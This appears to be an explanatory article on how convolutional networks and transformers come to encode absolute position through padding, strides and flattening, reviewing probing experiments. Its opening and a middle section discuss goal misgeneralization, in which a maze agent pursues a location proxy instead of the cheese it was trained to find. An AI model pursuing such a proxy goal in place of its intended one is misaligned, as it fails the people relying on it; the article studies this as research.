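# How neural networks encode absolute position, and how this lets them learn location-based proxy goals

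## What is absolute position, and why might a network not be expected to know it?

A neural network trained to find an object can instead learn the place where the object usually appears. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

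Absolute position is where something is in the fixed coordinates of the input, such as the row and column of a pixel in an image or the index of a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Relative position is the offset between two things in the input, and it does not change when both shift together. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The cat chased the dog." Putting "Suddenly" in front moves "cat" from second word to third but hardly changes the meaning. The dog still comes three words after the cat, and that offset determines who chased whom.

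Most networks that handle images or text are convolutional neural networks, transformers, or a mixture of the two. Researchers have often described both designs as insensitive to absolute position, and a short mathematical argument supports each description. The arguments are correct about the core operation of each design, but they do not apply to most of the networks that people build. They do explain why someone might not have expected the mouse's habit.

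### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over an image. At each location it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, a feature map, which records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each location. For a single row of pixels x and a filter w, the output at location t is

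y(t) = Σ_j w(j) x(t − j).

The location t determines which pixels go into the sum, but the weights are the same for every t. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) notes that the output of such a filter may indicate what is in a patch of the image but not where the patch is.

Write T_s for the operation that shifts an input by s places, and f for a layer or a whole network. Then f is translation equivariant if

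f(T_s x) = T_s f(x),

so that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Take a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour, which makes it a crude edge detector. On the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 it gives 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0, 0. Move the bright patch two places to the right and the output is 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, the same response two places further along. The general proof takes one line: replacing x(t) by x(t − s) in the formula above turns y(t) into y(t − s).

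Translation invariance is the stronger property that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged:

f(T_s x) = f(x).

The largest value in the edge detector's output is an invariant of this kind. It is 5 before the shift and 5 after it.

A classifier should usually be invariant to shifts, since a photograph of a dog shows a dog wherever the dog stands. The standard design stacks equivariant layers and discards location at the end. Global average pooling does this by replacing each feature map with its mean over all locations (global max pooling uses the largest value instead). A shift only rearranges the numbers that go into the mean, so the mean doesn't change. If one feature map responds to dogs' ears, its mean measures the average response to ears across the picture, and the ears' coordinates seem to be lost.

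Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, introduced global average pooling to replace flattening, which turns the last feature maps into one long vector and feeds it to fully connected layers. After flattening, a seven-by-seven feature map supplies 49 separate inputs, each with its own weight, so the network can count an ear at top left towards "dog" and an ear at bottom right against it. Lin and colleagues wanted fewer parameters and less overfitting, but also noted that pooling "sums out the spatial information", which makes the network more robust to shifts. Many later designs adopted it, including the widely used residual networks. In 2021 Islam, Kowal and colleagues, in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, called the complete loss of spatial information a "common assumption" and set out to refute it. Despite this refutation, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026),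 in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, still describe convolutional networks as "widely assumed to be translation-invariant".

The one-line proof depends on conditions that real networks break. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) sets them out for a grid that wraps round, so that its right edge adjoins its left. On such a grid, convolution is equivariant to every shift if the filter moves one cell at a time. If the filter moves in larger steps (a stride of two, say), convolution is equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of the stride. A layer with stride two on a wrapped grid can therefore respond differently to an object in an odd column and one in an even column, but it cannot distinguish the left half of the image from the right. A more serious departure from these conditions is that ordinary images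 do not wrap, so a network has to handle positions where its filter extends past an edge, usually by padding the image with zeros.

How far the effect of an edge reaches depends on the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a given unit (one number in a feature map). With filters three pixels wide and a stride of one, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch three pixels across, a unit in the second layer depends on a patch five pixels across, and each further layer adds two pixels. Larger strides and pooling make the patch grow faster. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) point out in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that the receptive field in modern networks is typically several times the size of the image, so even a unit at the centre of a late feature map can depend on what happens at all four borders.

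### Self-attention

A transformer treats its input as a collection of tokens, which for images are usually small square patches, and represents each token by a vector. Its central operation is self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of a whole architecture. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, turns the resulting scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

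o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

The weights depend only on what the tokens contain, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't change the result. The layer produces the same output vector for "cat" in "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat", because the same five words supply the keys and values. The remaining steps in a transformer layer act on each token separately, so adding layers doesn't make a token's output depend on word order. Dufter and colleagues write the general result as T(PX) = P T(X), where T is now the whole transformer, X holds the token vectors as rows and P is any reordering of them. Shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way. They call this invariance to order, but in the terms defined above it is equivariance, with reorderings in place of shifts.

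Bare self-attention retains less positional information than convolution. A convolutional filter has a left and a right side, so it retains relative position within its own width, but bare self-attention retains neither relative nor absolute position. It receives a sentence as an unordered set of words (with repeats), and an image as what *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) calls "a bag of pixels".

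Nobody could write or translate with such a model, so designers added information about token order. Vaswani and colleagues added a positional encoding, a signal that differs at each index, to each token's vector. Language models that generate text also use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with such a mask is no longer equivariant to reordering, even without a positional encoding. Transformers therefore get position largely by design, whereas convolutional networks got it from a detail of edge handling that few people had thought about.

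### How researchers look for position inside a network

Researchers usually test for position information with a probe, a small model trained on a frozen network's activations to see whether some piece of information can be read from them. Islam, Jia and Bruce took networks already trained to classify photographs, fixed their weights, and trained a small convolutional read-out to produce the same target map for every photograph, whatever its content. One such map brightens steadily from left to right. The read-out can reproduce the map on new photographs only if the activations carry coordinates or the read-out works out coordinates itself. To rule out the second possibility, they also trained the read-out directly on the pixels. A successful probe shows that position can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it to produce its own answers. Testing that requires moving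 the object and checking whether the network's answer changes.

### Shortcuts and proxy goals

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) ran a small experiment of that second kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. It had learned a location shortcut, which means it classified objects by their position instead of their shape.

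Nothing in the training images ruled this out. Shape would also have solved the task, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, and Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network would be prevented "by design" from using location. This is a common belief, but it is too strong for convolutional networks with ordinary padding.

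A classifier with a location shortcut gives wrong labels, but a system that acts can do something more purposeful, as the mouse did. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, E[Σ_t γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many methods, including the one that trained the mouse, also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a given situation. The policy is then called the actor and the value function the critic. Training makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate. The actor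 and critic can rely on different features of the same game, so it matters which of them researchers examine.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat a goal as a reward function. A proxy goal is a reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. For example, "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese" if the cheese is in the corner in most training mazes. They call each particular maze a level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on that level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally. In a distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese in the middle, a policy can be optimal for the proxy but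 not for the intended goal. A location proxy rewards reaching a particular place, and a directional proxy rewards moving one way, such as always to the right.

Goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, occurs when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but appears to pursue a reward other than the one it was trained on. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or wanders about. To formalize the definition, they compare the probability of the agent's path under two models: a mixture of agents that each seek some reward, and a mixture of fixed policies that seek nothing in particular. The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns low reward and its path is more probable under the reward-seeking mixture. This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not imply that the network stores a goal. It also does not always identify a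 single goal, because a path to the right-hand end of a level fits both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end".

### When a network learns the place instead of the thing

Langosco and colleagues list what goal misgeneralization requires: training varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but not afterwards, and a learning process inclined towards the proxy. For location in particular, and for classifiers as well as agents, the requirements come down to three conditions:

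1. Location predicts success in training.
2. The network can represent location.
3. Training favours location over the intended feature.

A policy may learn to go to the corner even if the corner predicts the cheese's location imperfectly. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 200. A policy that always takes the best route to the corner then loses at most 0.005 in expected return, so training that stops within 0.005 of the optimum may never remove this behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

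Convolution and self-attention matter here because they affect whether a network can represent location. If the equivariance argument held for real networks, a convolutional classifier with global pooling could not learn the stars-and-moons shortcut from any dataset. The implication for agents is less clear, because a network might recognize a corner by the look of two walls meeting instead of by its coordinates.

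The third condition is the hardest to assess. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets with two features, one of which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other agreed less often, but they scaled it up to make it more available. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied mainly on the less reliable feature. This bias was clear at 85% agreement and 64 times the scale, and it grew with the depth of the network, while linear models were relatively free of it. The same pattern appeared in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a standard residual network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted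 the label less reliably. The researchers placed the shapes at random, so location was not one of the competing features. The result makes it plausible that a network would rely on an easily extracted location over a small piece of cheese, but how available location is in a given network remains to be measured.

Position information can help or hurt, depending on the task. Photographers hold their cameras upright, so sky is usually above ground and, as Kayhan and van Gemert mention, sofas tend to be near the bottom of the picture. A network that labels every pixel of a street scene does better when it can use such regularities, while one that recognises textures can do worse. Some tasks require position. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone planner in which different regions of the image correspond to different routes, so the same features require different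 outputs in different places. Its designers had supplied each region's direction through an explicit change of coordinates. Removing that step did no noticeable harm, which they attributed to zero padding already giving the network position information. This information becomes a problem when the right answer should not depend on location but happens to correlate with it in the training data.

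## How do padding and image borders tell a convolutional network where things are?

Designers pad images and feature maps with zeros mainly to stop the maps from shrinking. A filter three cells wide needs a neighbour on each side, so without padding it has no output for the outermost cells, and every layer trims one cell from each edge. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) lists the benefits of a constant size, such as being able to stack many layers on inputs of any size and combine maps from different layers. The zeros lie at the edge of every image, so as a side effect they give the filters a fixed landmark.

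### From a row of ones to coordinates

Take a row of seven cells that all hold a 1, so that the content gives no hint of position. The filter [1, 1, 1] replaces each cell by the sum of that cell and its two neighbours, with a 0 standing in beyond each end. Three layers of this filter give:

| Layer | Values in the seven cells |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
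| 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| 3 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

In the first layer only the two end cells differ from the rest, because only their windows include a padded zero. In the second layer the low end value enters its neighbour's sum, so the difference moves one cell inwards. After three layers the values are 13 at the edge, then 22, 26 and 27, so each distance from the border has its own value. In a longer row all the cells further in would also hold 27, and distinguishing them would take more layers.

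Most of these values occur twice because the row and the filter are both mirror-symmetric. An asymmetric filter distinguishes left from right. For example, y[t] = x[t−1] + x[t] adds each cell to its left-hand neighbour, so it uses the padding on the left but never on the right. Applied three times to the same seven ones, it gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, then 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, then 1, 4, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8. A layer in a real network has dozens or hundreds of filters. One can mark the left border, its mirror image can mark the right, and two more can mark the top and bottom. Later layers can combine these four signals into something like a row and column number.

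Real images are not uniform, so a unit's value there mixes content with distance from the border. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, separate the two by averaging. They study networks that generate pictures from random noise, and they treat a stack of layers as a single layer with one large filter. If the noise has the same distribution everywhere, the average activation at location i is

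E(y_i) = c · Σ_k w_k · 1[input k is not padding] + b,

where the w_k are the filter's weights, c and b are constants, and the bracket equals 1 for a real input and 0 for a padded one. Without padding every weight counts at every location, so the average is the same everywhere. With padding the sum loses whichever weights fall on zeros. The top-left corner gets a combination of lost weights that occurs nowhere else, while locations in the middle may lose none and share one average.

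The generators depend on this signal. SinGAN, a generator that learns from a single picture, normally keeps the sky above the ground. When Xu and colleagues removed its padding, it still produced convincing balloon textures but no longer arranged them into a scene. With padding, it generated a school of fish better near the borders than in the centre, where the padding signal is weakest.

Zero padding can reveal the border even when an image is entirely black. Alsallakh and colleagues fed such an image to a traffic-light detector and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average map was uniform because the black pixels equalled the padding. But each layer adds a learned constant, the bias, so the second layer received non-zero values next to padded zeros. Its average map had a rim one pixel wide, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides.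 The rim widened in later layers, much as the end values spread inwards in the row of ones.

On a grid that wraps around, a convolutional network must turn a uniform input into a uniform output. Zero padding removes this restriction. In *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, Hwang and Kang (2022) prove that a sufficiently large, purely convolutional network with zero padding can approximate any continuous function whose output has the same spatial shape as its input, such as one that replaces every pixel with its column number. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them.

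Trained networks do contain filters that detect the border. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) examined three networks trained to classify photographs. They compared each filter's activations along the four borders with its activations in the interior, including the most extreme ones, to avoid counting ordinary edge detectors. By their criterion, 81 filters in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet were border detectors, about 2% of the filters they examined. The count depends on the threshold, and a slightly looser one gives 193 for ResNet-50. About three-quarters of the detectors responded to only one side, like the asymmetric filter above. Another filter, which their criterion missed, responded along the second row from the top. Its window there contains no padding, so an earlier layer must have passed on the border signal. This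 response disappeared when they padded with reflected pixels instead of zeros.

To test whether these filters affect the classifier's answers, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched only the 81 border detectors in ResNet-50 to reflected padding. In relative terms, the average probability of "cheetah" rose by 10% and that of "drum" fell by 9%, while switching the same number of other filters left most classes almost unchanged. Yet only 67 of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most received a different label, so the border signal seldom changes this classifier's answer on ordinary photographs.

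### How often a filter uses each pixel

Kayhan and van Gemert analyse the border from the input side, by counting how many times a filter uses each pixel. Suppose a row has n pixels and the filter has 2k + 1 weights. A pixel far from the ends meets every weight once as the filter slides past, so its count is 2k + 1. Near an end, the count depends on how far the filter may slide:

- Valid convolution uses no padding. The filter's centre visits positions k + 1 to n − k, and the output is 2k cells shorter than the input.
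- Same convolution adds k zeros at each end. The centre visits positions 1 to n, and the output is as long as the input.
- Full convolution adds 2k zeros at each end. The centre visits positions 1 − k to n + k, and the output is 2k cells longer than the input.

For a row of at least 4k pixels, the number of times that the filter uses the pixel at position a is then

C_valid(a) = min(a, n − a + 1, 2k + 1)

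C_same(a) = min(a + k, n − a + k + 1, 2k + 1)

C_full(a) = 2k + 1.

The table below lists the counts for seven pixels and a filter of three weights (n = 7, k = 1). The last column gives the output of the filter [1, 1, 1] on a row of ones.

| Convolution | Uses of each pixel | Output on a row of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Same, zero padding | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
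| Full, zero padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |

A "same" convolution with circular padding, which pads each edge with values from the opposite edge, also uses every pixel 2k + 1 times, but it puts pixels from opposite sides of the image next to each other.

In two dimensions, a pixel's row and column counts multiply. A three-by-three filter uses an interior pixel nine times. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that it uses a corner pixel once under "valid" convolution, four times under "same" convolution and nine times under "full" convolution.

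The inequality grows with depth. In the three-layer example with same padding, 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 are also the numbers of paths from each input cell to the final map, so the centre cell has about twice as many as an end cell. Without padding, three layers reduce the seven cells to a single output, and the path counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. Alsallakh and colleagues drew the corresponding maps for VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, and found that large areas of the input contributed very little if the network had no padding.

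Full convolution adds the most zeros at the edge and still treats every pixel alike, so the zeros are not harmful in themselves. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding* (2023) similarly finds that convolution preserves translation equivariance when zero padding lets the output expand, but can lose it when the output contracts.

### A one-layer network that separates top left from bottom right

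A missing filter position can change the output completely. Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same image patch at either the top left or the bottom right of a larger image and trained a network to classify the patch's position. The network had one convolutional layer with a single five-by-five filter and ordinary zero padding, followed by a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, and global max pooling. It classified the positions perfectly. If pooling had removed location information, it should have done no better than chance.

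In one dimension, the filter y[t] = x[t+1] copies every value one cell to the left. If the only bright pixel is at the right-hand end, the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and its maximum is 1. If the bright pixel is at the left-hand end, its copy falls outside the output, so every output value is 0 and so is the maximum. Global pooling discards the coordinates of the responses, as intended, but the convolution has already deleted one response because of where the pixel was. A five-by-five filter can do the same diagonally by shifting its responses up and to the left, so that those from a patch in the top-left corner fall outside the map. Full convolution keeps these responses because its output includes the extra cells.

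### How far from the border the signal reaches

A single five-by-five filter can delete responses only within two pixels of an edge. To test how far a deep network can extend this effect, Kayhan and van Gemert took 3,000 photographs from the ImageNet classification dataset and shrank each to 56 by 56 pixels. They made two images from each photograph by pasting it into the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square 112 pixels wide. They then added a black border of 0, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels around each square and tested whether networks could identify the corner.

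The researchers compared BagNet-33, a residual network with a receptive field restricted to 33 pixels, with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have much larger receptive fields. They used three versions of each network: one with fixed random convolutional weights, one with fixed weights from ordinary ImageNet training, and one trained from scratch on the corner task.

Every version could identify the corner when the border was narrow. Networks with random weights succeeded only when the patch was relatively close to the image edge. Those with ImageNet weights succeeded with the patch further in, although nobody had trained their filters to report location, and those trained from scratch succeeded at the greatest distances. BagNet-33 failed when the patch was far from the edge, as expected if the location signal has to come from there. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels.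 No pixel in the usual 224 by 224 ImageNet input is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so edge effects can supply location anywhere in the picture.

The networks in this experiment had labelled examples of the two corners, so the result shows that location is available, but not that an ordinary classifier would use it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives evidence about whether networks use location. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Kamb and Ganguli derived formulas for the best possible denoiser under different restrictions, and compared the formulas' predictions with the images that trained networks produced from the same noise. In one version of the theory, a pixel's update depends only on the patch around it, including any padding. In another, it also depends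 on the pixel's exact location.

On 32-by-32-pixel photographs of faces, the padding-only theory predicted the output of a residual network well. The network's receptive field was at most 17 pixels wide, so the border could not affect an update near the centre at any single step. A U-Net, whose receptive field covered the whole image, fitted the exact-location theory better than the padding-only theory. But on handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs of assorted objects, the U-Net fitted the padding-only theory better, even though it could have worked out exact locations. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that faces differ because eyes, noses and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every picture. If so, the U-Net used location throughout the image only for kinds of images where location predicted the content.

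### What happens without padding

Published results on unpadded networks seem to conflict. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". In earlier experiments by Islam and colleagues, removing the padding from the classifier VGG-16 reduced the correlation between the read-out's map and a true left-to-right map from 0.74 to 0.38. But Kayhan and van Gemert call valid convolution, which adds no padding, the most open to exploitation, and it produced the heaviest reliance on location in their test with coloured blocks.

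The read-out has to recover a coordinate at each location from the activations near it. In an unpadded network, every unit in a layer applies the same function to its own window, so its value depends on the window's contents and not on where the window lies. For example, if three layers each apply the filter [1, 1, 1] to a row of seven ones, the first outputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, the second 9, 9, 9, and the third 27. Within each layer the values are identical, so none of them marks an edge.

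Kayhan and van Gemert looked at the pooled output for the whole image, which does depend on where an object lies, because pixels near the border enter fewer windows. Suppose a row contains a single bright pixel and an unpadded layer applies [1, 1, 1]. The outputs add up to 1 if the pixel is in an end cell, 2 if it is one cell further in, and 3 otherwise, so their average depends on the pixel's position. The maximum can depend on position too. The copying filter y[t] = x[t+1] loses a pixel in the first cell under same convolution, but without padding it loses a pixel in either of the first two. In general, a filter of width 2k + 1 with its only weight at one end loses k cells under same convolution and 2k under valid.

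Full convolution has the opposite pattern. Its individual outputs on the row of ones differ near the edges (1, 2, 3 and so on), while a single bright pixel contributes the same total wherever it is. This fits the 2020 experiments by Islam and colleagues, in which the read-out recovered position better with two pixels of its own padding than with one.

The remaining correlation of 0.38 is harder to interpret. In *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020) point out that removing padding also shrinks VGG-16's last feature map from seven by seven to a single cell. They make this objection to comparisons of task accuracy, where the unpadded network did much worse, but it also applies to the read-out because a single cell cannot vary across the image. Some of the fall from 0.74 may therefore be due to lost resolution.

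Researchers often stretch the smaller maps of an unpadded network to a common size before combining them, and the maps then no longer line up exactly. This misalignment varies between the centre and the border, and in their 2021 study Islam and colleagues consider it plausible that a network could extract position from it even without padding.

Murase and colleagues avoided the change in size by replacing zero padding with reflected pixels. They trained a U-Net to outline organs in chest X-rays and heart scans. The two kinds of padding did equally well on clean images, but the zero-padded network was more accurate on chest X-rays with added noise. This suggests that position helped mainly when the image content was hard to read.

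### Strides, uneven padding and blind spots

Strides larger than one cell, which networks use to shrink their maps, provide another source of position information. With a stride of two and an ordinary amount of padding, the filter can reach the padding on only one side. Suppose a row of eight ones has a zero added at each end, and the filter [1, 1, 1] moves along it two cells at a time. The first window includes the left-hand zero, but the last window stops before the right-hand zero. The output is 2, 3, 3, 3, which distinguishes left from right even though the filter is symmetric. A row of seven ones gives 2, 3, 3, 2, because the last window then includes the right-hand zero.

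The general condition for even padding, which Alsallakh and colleagues derive, is

input size = stride × (output size − 1) + filter width − 2 × padding.

A filter three cells wide, with a stride of two and one cell of padding, uses the padding on all sides only if the input size is odd. Residual networks usually receive images 224 pixels wide and halve them five times, to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so every halving layer receives an input of even size. All five layers therefore apply their padding only at the top and left.

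Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided average filters around these layers in trained networks. When they added one row and one column to the images, making them 225 by 225, and retrained the networks, most of the asymmetry went away. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five classifiers they tried, although the extra pixels carried no information about the picture.

A detector found a clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a driving sequence but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly in the picture. Feeding the detector an empty image revealed lines in its feature maps, parallel to the borders. These lines raised the score for "background" in a band near the top. A traffic light inside this band received a detection score of only 7%, but shifting the whole scene up or down restored a high score. Small objects are especially vulnerable to such a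 blind spot because they can fit entirely inside it.

Mirror padding, which fills the border with reflected pixels, made the light detectable in the former blind spots. Retraining the detector with it raised average precision from 49.6% to 57%, under the common criterion that a predicted box must overlap the true one by at least half. The leaked position information had harmed the detector, because the task gave no reason to ignore traffic lights in that band.

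Alsallakh and colleagues also suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why other groups found position information in convolutional networks, since those groups used input sizes that cause it. This may be true of the residual networks, but it can't explain every result. Islam and colleagues recovered position from VGG-16 using 224-pixel inputs. VGG-16 halves its maps by pooling without padding, and a 224-pixel input satisfies the condition above at every halving, so uneven padding can't account for that result. Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network also needed only the border to determine position.

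Subsampling has a second effect, even without padding. When the filter is wider than the stride, neighbouring pixels enter different numbers of windows. A filter three cells wide with a stride of two uses interior pixels alternately once and twice, which produces a checkerboard in two dimensions. This pattern repeats across the image, but if the image size doesn't fit the stride, the filter can miss the last row or column. Alsallakh and colleagues show this for VGG-19 with an input 127 pixels wide, where pixels at the bottom and right contribute less than those at the top and left.

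### Flattening gives every location its own weights

All of these effects depend on borders or strides. Flattening the last feature map for a fully connected, or dense, layer is a much more direct source of position. For a feature map y, one output of the dense layer is

z = Σ_t v_t y[t] + b,

where v_t is the weight for location t. If the map is 1 where a filter has detected an object and 0 elsewhere, then z equals the weight for the object's location plus b. With v_t = t and b = 0, the output is the object's coordinate. One layer is enough, and circular padding would not prevent it.

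Training also ties such a layer to where features appear in the training data. The gradient that updates v_t is proportional to y[t], so the weight for a location gets no update from a feature that never appears there. If an object always appears at the top right in training, the layer learns to respond to it there, but its response elsewhere depends on weights set by other images or by random initialization. Under global average pooling, all locations share one weight, so what the layer learns at the top right also applies to the rest of the image, apart from the border effects above.

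Kayhan and van Gemert note that early convolutional classifiers ended in dense layers, as did the VGG networks. Early image generators reversed this order. A dense layer with separate weights for each location turned the random input into a small feature map, and convolutions then enlarged it. The dense layer therefore gave the convolutions positional information from the start. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that two of these generators, DCGAN and PGGAN, relied on zero padding for position much more than the researchers had expected.

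## How much position information do trained convolutional networks hold?

Islam and colleagues used their 2020 probe to test whether VGG-16 and ResNet-152, two standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, retain the position information that padding supplies. A network trained only to name objects has little obvious use for this information and could discard it.

### Reading coordinates from a frozen classifier

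The procedure had four steps:

1. They removed the classifier's final pooling and classification layers and froze the remaining weights.
2. They took feature maps from five successive stages of the network, resized them to 28 by 28 cells and stacked them.
3. On this stack they trained a single convolutional layer, with three-by-three filters and no padding, to output a fixed target map. They used 10,533 photographs and minimised the squared error at each pixel.
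4. They compared the output with the target on photographs from a different dataset, and on images that were entirely black, entirely white or random noise.

Besides the left-to-right map, the researchers used one that brightened from top to bottom and one with a bright spot in the middle. The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from darkest to brightest in the two maps. It is 1 if the orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the left-to-right map the scores were:

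| Input to the read-out | Photographs | Black | White | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| VGG-16 features | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.973 |

A blank image contains no clues to location, so the high scores on blank images must come from how the network handles borders. The read-out had no padding, so it could not have worked out the coordinates itself. With one pixel of zero padding, it scored 0.274 from the pixels alone. On photographs, the largest errors with ResNet-152 were on faces, people, cats and other objects, which suggests that responses to content partly obscure the coordinates.

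The top-to-bottom map and the central spot gave similar results. Maps of repeated stripes were harder, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53 on photographs. Striped maps have the same brightness at several separate coordinates, and a read-out with a single linear layer is poorly suited to producing that pattern.

Position was easier to read from deeper layers. When each stage of VGG-16 was tested separately, the correlation rose from 0.101 in the first stage to 0.344, 0.472, 0.610 and finally 0.657. Deeper stages have more channels (separate feature maps), which may explain part of the rise, but not the final increase, because the last two stages both have 512. The rise is consistent with a border signal spreading inwards from layer to layer.

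These correlations also depend on the read-out, so they do not measure a fixed quantity of information. On VGG-16, the read-out scored 0.542 with one-by-one filters and 0.828 with seven-by-seven filters. The correlations depend on the network's original task too. A VGG network trained to label every pixel scored 0.982, and one trained to pick out the most eye-catching object scored 0.969, compared with 0.742 for the classifier.

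Removing VGG-16's padding may also have lowered the correlation for a reason unrelated to position. Islam and colleagues kept the weights that the network had learned with padding, so every layer received inputs unlike those in training.

### Padding types and tasks

*Position, Padding and Predictions*, by Islam and colleagues, avoided this problem by training a separate network for each kind of padding. They used a five-layer version of VGG and applied the read-out to its last layer. The read-out's output correlated with the left-to-right map at 0.406 for zero padding, 0.296 for circular padding, 0.218 for replicated edge pixels, 0.212 for reflected pixels and 0.204 for no padding. Partial convolution, which also pads with zeros but scales up the output where the filter overlaps them, scored highest at 0.424.

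Networks with circular padding can hold position information even though convolution on a wrapped grid is fully equivariant. The left and right edges of a photograph rarely match, so joining them creates a seam that is always in the same place. An equivariant network can still pass on this landmark from its input. The researchers offer a similar explanation.

They also tested how padding affects ordinary tasks. DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel, was scored on street scenes by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. It scored 74.0% with zero padding, 73.9% with reflected padding and 69.1% with none. In the outermost 5% of the image, it scored 72.6% with zero padding and 71.9% with reflected padding. Most of padding's benefit in this task therefore doesn't depend on the zeros. For recognising ground surfaces from their texture, where location helps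 little, a ResNet-50 did better with reflected padding (85.0%) than with zeros (81.7%).

Another experiment gives weaker evidence about position. Islam and colleagues pasted small photographs into one cell of a 13-by-13 grid and trained a network to name the object. On a white background, accuracy was 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without it. On a black background, which can act like zero padding, accuracy was 81.7% with padding and 78.8% without it. They attribute the drop without padding on white to lost position information. But naming an object should not require its location, and they also found that a white background produced noisy activations around the photograph, which could explain much of the drop.

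### How position survives global average pooling

Global average pooling leaves only one number per channel, but the differences between channels can still encode position. Suppose one channel responds more strongly to objects on the left and another to objects on the right. After pooling, an object on the left might give the averages (0.9, 0.1), and the same object on the right (0.1, 0.9). Anyone who knows which channel produced each number can tell where the object was, but swapping the numbers at random destroys this information.

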